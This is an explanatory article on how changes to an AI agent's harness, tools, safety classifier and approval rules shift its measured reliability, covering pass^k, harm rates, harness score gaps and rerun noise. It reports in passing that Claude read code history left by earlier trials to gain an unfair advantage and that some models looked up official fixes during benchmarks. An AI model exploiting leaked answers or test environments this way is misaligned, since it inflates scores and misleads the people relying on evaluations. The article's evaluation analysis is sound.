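# How changes to an AI agent's harness, tools and safety filters alter its measured reliability

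## What an agent is made of and what its reliability record measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands, change a booking or issue a refund. The model alone only produces text. The program around it builds the model's input, runs the actions specified in the model's output, and determines when to continue, retry or stop. Engineers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts, which handle observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification and governance.

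An agent's reliability is how often it completes tasks correctly and how often it does damage. Any figure for it describes a whole configuration, which here means one model in one harness, with one fixed set of tools, settings, filters and approval rules. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that testing an agent means testing the harness and model working together.

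### One bug fix, turn by turn

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short session that begins with a user's request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. Before the model sees this request, the harness combines it with other information. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the harness adds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The additions include general instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current working directory. The user's request comes last.

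The model replies with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments, and here the model asks to run the project's test command. Before anything runs, the harness compares the call with its permission rules, which let some tools run automatically, forbid others, and hold the rest at an approval gate until a person agrees. A guardrail, meaning a check outside the main model that can block or redirect an action, may also act at this point. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a guardrail for the company's coding agent in which a safety classifier (itself a trained model) reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, such as mass deletion of files. Anthropic warns that the classifier may let some risky actions through and may occasionally stop harmless ones, an error known as a false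 block. If a call is denied, the session continues, and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

If the call goes through, the harness runs the tests, adds the output (three failures) to the history, and sends the longer history to the model. On the second turn, the model reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its fourth reply contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

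Longer jobs run into the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle in one call. Near that limit, the harness compacts the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. For example, if a user's first message forbade changes to a certain folder, that rule could be gone some hours later.

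The harness has an optional cap on turns. If the cap had been two, the session above would have ended after the model read the files but before it edited anything, and the task would have failed with the same model and the same bug.

### What can change while the weights stay the same

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The table lists the parts of a configuration that an operator or vendor can alter without changing the weights.

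| Part | Role in the bug fix | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and project instructions | Tell the model its role and the local rules | A reworded instruction about running tests |
| Tool set | Defines the functions the model can call, with their descriptions and formats | A new search tool, or a renamed argument |
| Context management | Decides which parts of the history the model still sees | Earlier compaction |
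| Reasoning effort | Sets how much the model thinks before it acts | "High" becomes "medium" |
| Limits, retries and stopping rules | End the loop or repeat a failed step | A cap on turns or on spending |
| Guardrails | Block or redirect requests, actions and outputs | A stricter safety classifier |
| Approval rules | Decide which actions wait for a person | File edits no longer need consent |
| Machine and sandbox | Run the commands and confine them | Less memory, or no network access |
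| Model access | Carries the input to the model and the reply back | A different hosting company or sampling setting |

The last row is easy to overlook. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that the same openly available model scored differently depending on which company hosted it. Some hosts cut replies short or returned errors. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed alike.

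Even the assumption that the weights are fixed needs checking, because identical code can run different models for different customers. If a developer builds on Anthropic's harness without naming a model, the default depends on the login method and subscription.

### Pass rate, harm rate, cost and consistency

The pass rate, the usual headline figure, is the share of tasks that a configuration completes correctly when it attempts each task once. It counts all failures equally, so an agent that gives up and one that deletes the wrong customer's order both score zero on the task.

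The harm rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent does something damaging or forbidden, therefore needs a separate count. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also measure how severe the harm is. They grade the worst violation in each offending task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, average those grades over the offending tasks, and multiply by the share of tasks with a violation. Minor breaches in 2% of tasks and severe breaches in 0.5% of tasks both score 0.005 on this measure, though few operators would consider them equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides rare catastrophes.

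Cost per solved task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard of June 2026 lists GPT 5.5, in a harness named Terminus 2, at $0.76 per test and 73.2% correct, or about $1.04 per solved task. Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness costs about $1.26 per solved task. Neither figure includes the time people spend identifying the failed tasks, which are about a quarter of the total.

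Consistency is whether a configuration that solved a task today would solve it again tomorrow. The common measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, introduced as the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If p is the chance of success in one attempt at one task, then for that task

pass^k = p^k.

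With p = 0.9 and k = 8 this gives 0.9^8, or about 0.43. An agent that handles a certain kind of refund correctly nine times in ten has a less than even chance of getting through eight such refunds without a mistake. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, and it suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep the good one.)

Testers don't know the true p, so they run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This ratio is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n recorded are all successes. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, the estimate is 0.35, compared with 0.43 if 18/20 is treated as the true p. Putting the observed rate straight into p^k overstates consistency on average because the curve bends upward, so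 observed rates above p raise the estimate more than equally likely rates the same distance below p lower it.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Anthropic points out that trials can fail together if they share leftover files or run short of the same memory. In some internal tests, Claude also gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials.

### How equal pass rates can hide different agents

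Across a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of each task's p^k, which generally differs from the average pass rate raised to the power k. Two configurations with the same 60% average pass rate can therefore have very different pass^8 scores. If one always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, its pass^8 is 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 is under 2%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows this difference by sorting tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and on none.

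In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind among current models. They built 507 business tasks, such as booking changes and insurance claims, in which a simulated user talks to the agent and a program then checks the final state of the database. Each model attempted each task 20 times with the same prompts and tools. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3 passed 57.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra solved 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 solved only 17.6%. On the tasks that each model did not always solve, Kimi-K3 therefore succeeded nearly half the time and GPT-6 Astra about a fifth of the time. An operator could learn which tasks not to give GPT-6 Astra, whereas most tasks carry some risk of failure with Kimi-K3.

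The two models also fail differently. Li and colleagues gave each failed attempt one dominant label, and "wrong state update" (the agent changed a record, and the result was not what the task required) covered 1.9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 8.2% of Kimi-K3's. As a share of all attempts, that is about 0.8% and 3.5%. These are rough proxies for a harm rate, since not every wrong update does lasting damage and a failure with one label can also involve a second fault. Still, a fourfold difference is hard to dismiss when the pass rates are a point apart. This experiment varied the model, not the harness, but a harness change could produce a similar difference, and a team that tracked only the pass rate would miss it.

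Agents with similar pass rates can also differ in cost. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill) and took more actions.

### Benchmark scores and operating records

Evidence about these quantities comes from two places. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. Five of them matter most here:

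- SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to resolve real GitHub issues from popular Python projects, and a fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.
- SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes, applies the same method to longer and more realistic feature changes.
- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs at the command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.
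- GAIA tests a general assistant on questions that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.
- CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the computational results of published research.

Running the old and new configurations on the same tasks allows a fair comparison, as long as it accounts for how much the score moves when nothing but the run changes. The usual practice of one attempt per task doesn't measure consistency, however, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes SWE-bench for this. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. OpenAI had also audited the problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59% of those had flawed tests that reject working solutions.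 Both faults distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between harnesses around one model, where the training exposure is the same on both sides. They probably still make harness comparisons less sensitive, since a harness can add little to a problem whose answer the model remembers.

An operating record is the log of successes, failures and harms from an agent's actual use. It covers the work people care about, which a benchmark may not. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, built tasks from recordings of real terminal sessions and found that agents' scores on them correlated only weakly with their Terminal-Bench scores (r = 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study covered eight models and six agents, so the coefficient can't be very precise, but it gives little reason to use a benchmark score in place of an operating record.

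An agent's measured reliability also depends on the mix of tasks it receives. Suppose an agent completes 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of requests are easy, its overall success rate is 88%. Once users trust it more and half of their requests are hard, the rate drops to 77.5%, even though the agent's configuration hasn't changed. A harness improvement released in the same month would look like a regression.

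The record is also hard to grade. Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems, and notes that user feedback is sparse and skews toward severe problems. Logs can be misleading too. Anthropic's harness labels a session "success" when the model finishes normally, whether or not the bug is gone. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so a log of clean endings would have counted them as successes.

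### A record for a system that keeps changing

Operators use such records to decide how much an agent may do alone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, and stricter requirements as autonomy grows. They reason that a person who reviews each output catches errors, while an unattended agent has no reviewer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but too unreliable to run autonomously.

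The system given a permission is often not the one that produced the record, although a rule of this kind assumes they are the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a coding agent's harness updating itself without any action by the user. The five harnesses in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so three months of logs may combine results from about twenty to more than two hundred versions. Some releases also change how the agent is supervised. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, version 2.1.283 made the classifier-based auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, whereas earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans. For users outside those plans, logs from before that release describe an agent under a different default approval rule.

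It is hard to decide how much of the old record should count for the new configuration. If every release reset the record, an agent updated weekly would never build up enough evidence to justify letting it work independently. Never resetting it, however, could lead people to trust an untested system because of its predecessor's record.

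## Large score gaps between harnesses running the same model

How much an agent's past results should still count after a change depends partly on how much the harness can affect the score. The largest measured effects come from switching harnesses while keeping the same model, which is a much bigger change than a weekly release. Several of these switches moved the score by more than 20 points, though other studies found small differences or none. Some of the large gaps were partly due to grading, failed API calls or a poor connection to the test.

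### CORE-Bench: a harness gain and a grading gain

The clearest early case dates from December 2025. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that runs many models through standard harnesses, had reported a CORE-Bench score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness named CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code and got 78%. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL's team reports that it confirmed his result and then corrected the grading, which raised the score to 95%.

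Only the first of those increases came from the harness. Judging by the percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the set appears to have 45 tasks, so changing the harness raised the number Opus 4.5 solved from 19 to 35 under the same grading. The rise from 78% to 95% came from corrections to the grading and task set, with the agent unchanged. The team accepted answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, some over tiny rounding differences, and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online.

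Claude Code should therefore not be credited with the full rise from 42% to 95%, because the leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for its run. If CORE-Agent had also produced acceptable answers on all eight regraded tasks, its corrected score would be about 61%, and the gap would be 34 points. If it had produced none on those tasks, the gap would be 52 points. The harness effect is large either way. Claude Code was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole set against at least $153 for CORE-Agent.

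The same swap had quite different effects on other Claude models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The loss for Opus 4.1 is four tasks, and each score comes from a single run, so it could be chance. The sixteen-task difference for Opus 4.5 is much harder to dismiss as chance. The two Sonnet comparisons are further weakened because the leaderboard lists a "high" reasoning setting for their CORE-Agent scores and no setting for Claude Code.

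HAL's team was unsure what caused the jump and offered two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Neither guess fits the table perfectly, since Sonnet 4 is from the older generation and still gained 14 points. The team had designed its leaderboard on the assumption that one harness could be used to compare many models fairly, and it began to reconsider that assumption after this result.

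### Other comparisons of 2025 models

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses written for one benchmark with a generalist harness that works on several. The specialized harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. A difference in the same direction across so many models is better evidence than one large gap from one run. But the generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so an operator might reasonably prefer it for easy work.

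Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5's scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6% in Codex CLI. Those scores come from separate submissions, not from a single experiment, so differences in time limits or settings may explain part of the 16-point gap.

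The API through which a harness calls the model can also create a score gap. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the common format that most harnesses use. That difference is as large as many of the harness effects in the literature. A team that changes its harness and API at the same time can't tell which change affected the score.

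### Gaps among 2026 models

Newer models show large gaps too. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 office tasks that mix languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, 0.805 in Hermes, 0.778 in OpenClaw and 0.698 in Codex. All four harnesses had the same inputs and half an hour per task.

A script awards partial credit for each deliverable, so these scores aren't pass rates. The published figure is the average from the best of three complete runs. Li, Liu and colleagues also report scores based on the best of three attempts at each task separately, which shrinks the gap between Claude Code and Codex from 0.225 to 0.141. Some of the shortfall in Codex therefore came from work that Opus 4.8 could do in Codex but didn't do every time. Scores for GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese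 developer Z.ai, varied by less than 0.01 across the same four harnesses.

A wider comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the usual gap. It tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, also with partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. This was partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read text files through the command line. In some Goose tasks, Qwen also reached the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

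Average scores understate some of the differences in finished work. GLM-5.3 met every requirement on 22.3% of tasks in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode, although its average scores were close, at 68.6 and 70.3. Switching from Codex to OpenCode would give about 60% more successes to an operator who needs a complete refund or database repair, but would make little difference to one who can use a half-finished report. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a rerun could change any of these figures.

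### A preregistered test on GAIA

With seven harnesses and ten models, a researcher can pick out a striking pair after seeing the results. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, makes this harder. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a preregistered comparison of three harnesses, with five models and three attempts per question. The first harness, ReAct, was a plain loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out under a fresh prompt.

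On GAIA's 86 Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. These scores exclude attempts that broke because Anthropic's API returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't read. If those attempts count as failures, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 14.

There is a case for each figure. Leaving out the broken attempts is reasonable because the API fault had nothing to do with how well the harness organizes work. But those attempts broke when a request to fetch a web page failed, and questions that need hard-to-fetch pages may well be harder than average. Nearly a fifth of Opus 4.7's Level 2 attempts in the planner-actor-rater harness ended without completing, so excluding them could inflate its score. The lower figure is more relevant to an operating record, because users don't get their answer whatever caused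 the failure.

The harnesses also had different tools. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Starace therefore treats the comparison between the two planning harnesses, which share a tool set, as the clean test of how structure affects scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 75.2% at Level 2 with the planner, actor and rater, and 86.0% with the written plan. This 10.8-point gap is smaller than the 28-point one, but it is probably closer to what redesigning the loop can do when the tools stay the same. Starace also turned off extended reasoning for every model, against the original plan, so the gaps might differ at the settings people normally use.

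### When the gap measures the connection to the test

The largest gap came from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, and had little to do with the agent's skill. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages. The agent solved 19.3% of the issues with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs.

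SWE-bench's grader reads only a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines in a strict format. Under the minimal adapter, the model had to write the patch itself as its final answer. One wrong line number or a missing line break at the end could make the patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches failed to apply. Under the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and a program generated the patch, and fewer than 1.5% failed to apply. Among the patches that did apply, roughly 62% solved the issue with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from a formatting problem that an operator whose agent edits files in place would not have. The full adapter also used a different prompt and a cleaner workspace, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

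Zheng and colleagues also found a leak in the test environment. The folders for most of the languages still contained later versions of the code, including the official fixes, which an agent could look up in the project's history. When the researchers removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. These were single runs, but none of the eight models' scores rose. If one tester removes the history and another doesn't, their results will differ by an amount that depends on the model, and the difference will look like a harness effect.

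With the adapter and the folders fixed, Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses under the same task prompt and a one-hour limit, again with three runs each. The largest remaining gap between harnesses was 24.3 percentage points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gap was about 10 points, from 71.5% in GenericAgent to 81.7% in Hermes. This is some of the best-controlled evidence that the choice of harness affects scores on coding tasks. The choice also affected cost. With the DeepSeek model, ZeroClaw solved 76.1% of the issues for $99, and GenericAgent solved 71.5% for $12.

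### When the better harness depends on the model

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, separates score differences among configurations into effects of the model, the harness, the interaction between the two, and variation between repeated runs. Interaction means that the effect of changing the harness depends on the model. Without it, a harness that added five points to one model's score would add five to every other model's.

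*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a strong interaction on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The OpenHands and PI harnesses both work with models from many vendors.

| Model | OpenHands | PI | Change from OpenHands to PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 points |

Averaged over the two models, OpenHands scores 53.2% and PI 45.2%. But a team using GPT-6 Astra that chose OpenHands because of this average would score 11 points lower than with PI. The ranking of the models also depends on the harness, since Claude Opus 5 leads with OpenHands but trails by 30 points with PI.

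Yao and colleagues give a formula for the size of the interaction. For model m in harness h, it is

I(m, h) = Q(m, h) − Q(m) − Q(h) + Q,

where Q(m, h) is the score of the pair, Q(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, Q(h) is the harness's average over all models, and Q is the average of everything. The result is how far the pair lands above or below what one would predict from a generally good model and a generally good harness. For Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands the sum is 57.14 − 43.65 − 53.17 + 49.21, or about 9.5 points above the prediction. In a two-by-two table the other three cells are always off by the same amount, up or down.

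Each cell in the table comes from one counted run per task. Claude Opus 5 solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI, a gap too large to attribute to chance. GPT-6 Astra solved only seven more in PI than in OpenHands, so the evidence that PI suits it better is weaker than the evidence that the two models respond differently. The harnesses also had different step limits, and Li, Zhou and colleagues warn that a "high" reasoning setting may not produce the same amount of thinking in each. In the logs, they traced one difference involving commands that hang. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and GPT-6 Astra usually set its own.

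Vendor tuning is an obvious possible explanation for interactions like this, since a company can train its model inside its own harness. The high score of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on PolyWorkBench is consistent with that, but the wider evidence is mixed. In the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points over the runner-up, but it scored 7.9 points below OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra. On PolyWorkBench, GPT-5.5 did about as well in Claude Code (0.815) as in Codex (0.808). A vendor's own harness is a sensible first choice, but switching to it may not improve reliability.

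Reversals as sharp as the one in the table are also not typical. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each of ten models on one set of tasks, then measured the results on a separate set. Compared with using a single good harness for all ten models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score almost unchanged. In the coding tests by Zheng and colleagues, Hermes came first with all three models. So some harnesses are better than others across many models, and the specific pairing of model and harness usually has a smaller effect, though it is occasionally huge.

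### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across the seven harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen, an extreme case. This gives some support to the idea that gaps between harnesses shrink as models improve, because a capable model can work around a clumsy tool or a vague error message.

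Starace had also predicted that the gap between harnesses would shrink as models became more capable, but it did so only on the easier questions. Excluding the broken attempts, the gap between the best and worst harness at GAIA's Level 1 was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the more capable Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The gap probably shrank only at Level 1 because strong models get most easy questions right in any harness, which leaves less room for a difference than on harder questions.

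The measured effect of the harness also depends on the metric. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and its score was among the steadiest across harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23.0% to 32.1% depending on the harness. An operator who upgrades to a stronger model and then gives it harder work may find that the harness matters as much as before.

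## Telling a harness effect from the noise of a rerun

An agent rarely does the same thing twice, so its score varies between runs even when its setup stays the same. Many of the published gaps between harnesses come from a single run of each, so part of each gap might be due to chance. Rerunning the same configuration on the same tasks shows how large that chance variation is. A difference between two harnesses is evidence about the harnesses only if it is larger than the differences between reruns.

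### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between reruns on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks each word, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a team that ran its agent once could have reported a score anywhere between them.

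Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word. The servers that run models group requests together and split the arithmetic across chips, which leaves tiny rounding differences. These can change a word early on and lead the agent to act differently from then on. Most pairs of runs diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Some harness effects are far larger than this noise. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in the R2E-Gym harness. Its worst run in the minimal harness scored more than 20 points above its best run in R2E-Gym.

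A flip is a task that passes in one run and fails in another, and the flip rate is the share of tasks that flip. Flips go in both directions and mostly cancel, so the flip rate is usually well above the change in score. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, incidentally measures the flip rate between reruns. In one of its set-ups, a simulated user gives feedback only after a first attempt fails, so first attempts should match those in the set-up without feedback. At temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 tasks flipped between the two sets of first attempts with one model, and 12.7% of 820 with another.

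### A test that counts only the flips

Suppose an agent attempts 45 tasks in harness A and the same 45 in harness B, and six tasks flip. The other 39 had the same outcome in both, so they carry no information about which harness is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the six. If the harness makes no difference, each flip is as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The chance that all six favor the same side is

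p = 2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 0.03,

which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If five flips favor B and one favors A, p rises to 2 × (1 + 6)/64, or about 0.22. So on 45 tasks a 13-point lead can barely pass the test, and a 9-point lead with one flip the other way is nowhere near.

Published totals alone are sometimes enough for the test to show whether a difference is significant. When Claude Opus 4.1 moved to Claude Code on CORE-Bench, it solved four fewer tasks. Even if those four were the only tasks whose outcome changed, p would be 0.125, so the loss can't be significant. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks after the same move. That gain is significant even in the least favorable case, where 26 tasks went from failed to solved and 10 went from solved to failed, which gives a p of about 0.01.

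### Seven models in three harnesses, with reruns

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the effects of harness swaps and reruns on the same scale. They ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic compaction. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and stops when the history outgrows the context window.

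The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which annotators had judged would take a programmer more than an hour. Four models also attempted the rest, of which 445 could be graded. Liu and Han reran every model at least once. They also cut off internet access, because in earlier runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

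On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, and swapping the model flipped 26%.

A harness could still have its own strengths if it repeatedly solved the same tasks that another harness failed. Liu and Han looked for this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each of the two rounds of runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models instead, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are too small to prove much, but the files that the agents edited show a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, similarity was 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 between harnesses and 0.74 between models.

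Other evidence about which tasks a harness solves needs the same baseline of unchanged reruns. *Pairing Matters* (2026) found that Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses, but only 5 in all six. Six unchanged runs in one harness would also solve more tasks in at least one run than in all six, so differences between the harnesses can't explain the whole gap.

No harness led on average scores. Each of the three came first on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on the remaining one. Averaged over the models, the largest gap between harnesses on the hard tasks was 1.5 points.

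A test may find no significant difference only because it was too weak to detect one. Liu and Han therefore also checked whether their data could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. They computed a 90% interval for the difference between each pair of harnesses on the larger task set, and in eight of the twelve comparisons the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. The other four all compared OpenCode with another harness on a Qwen model. The table gives the pass rates, with a second number where there was a rerun.

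| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though mini-SWE-agent has one tool and Claude Code is one of the most heavily engineered products available. Cost varied more, but only for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved hard task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

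### Where OpenCode lost and where it led

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is OpenCode's cap of 32,000 tokens on a single model reply. The model sometimes kept reasoning until it hit the cap, and OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue after that, so 34 attempts ended there. Of those attempts, 33 failed and 32 ended before the agent had changed any files. Claude Code's replies hit its own cap in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cap.

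Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways, and neither result was conclusive. Raising OpenCode's cap to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode the same "continue" message that Claude Code uses raised its average on 41 failed tasks from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29). OpenCode received the message in only 15% of the new attempts, although the cap had cut off 33 of the 41 original ones. Hitting the cap is partly chance, so many of these tasks would have recovered on an ordinary rerun. Excluding every task where either harness hit a limit or lost an attempt to a technical fault shrinks OpenCode's deficit to between 3.4 and 4.6 points, so the cap probably explains about half of it.

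With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, giving OpenCode an average lead of 14 points. The repeated runs make this gap more credible than one from single runs. But it is also the largest gap among 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, and the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the other 445 tasks. The loss with Qwen3.8-27B is better established, because it comes from ten times as many tasks and has a plausible mechanism.

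### What 45 tasks and 445 tasks can detect

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The detectable difference is usually defined as the smallest one that the test would find four times in five. For McNemar's test on n tasks with a flip rate f, it is roughly

2.8 × √(f/n),

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 0.05 threshold) and 0.84 (for 80% power). With a flip rate of 14% and 445 tasks, this gives about 5 points, close to Liu and Han's exact calculation. Detecting a 2-point difference from one run per side would take about 2,700 tasks, more than five times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

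The formula no longer works at 45 tasks. Two runs disagree on about six tasks, and with fewer than six flips the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. At that flip rate, no difference on the hard set, whatever its size, would have an 80% chance of being detected, and a real difference of 13 points would be missed about half the time. Forty-five tasks are still enough to detect a swap that changes many more outcomes, as the move to Claude Code did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

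Adding tasks doesn't fully protect against a lucky run either. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant, but a team that had only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

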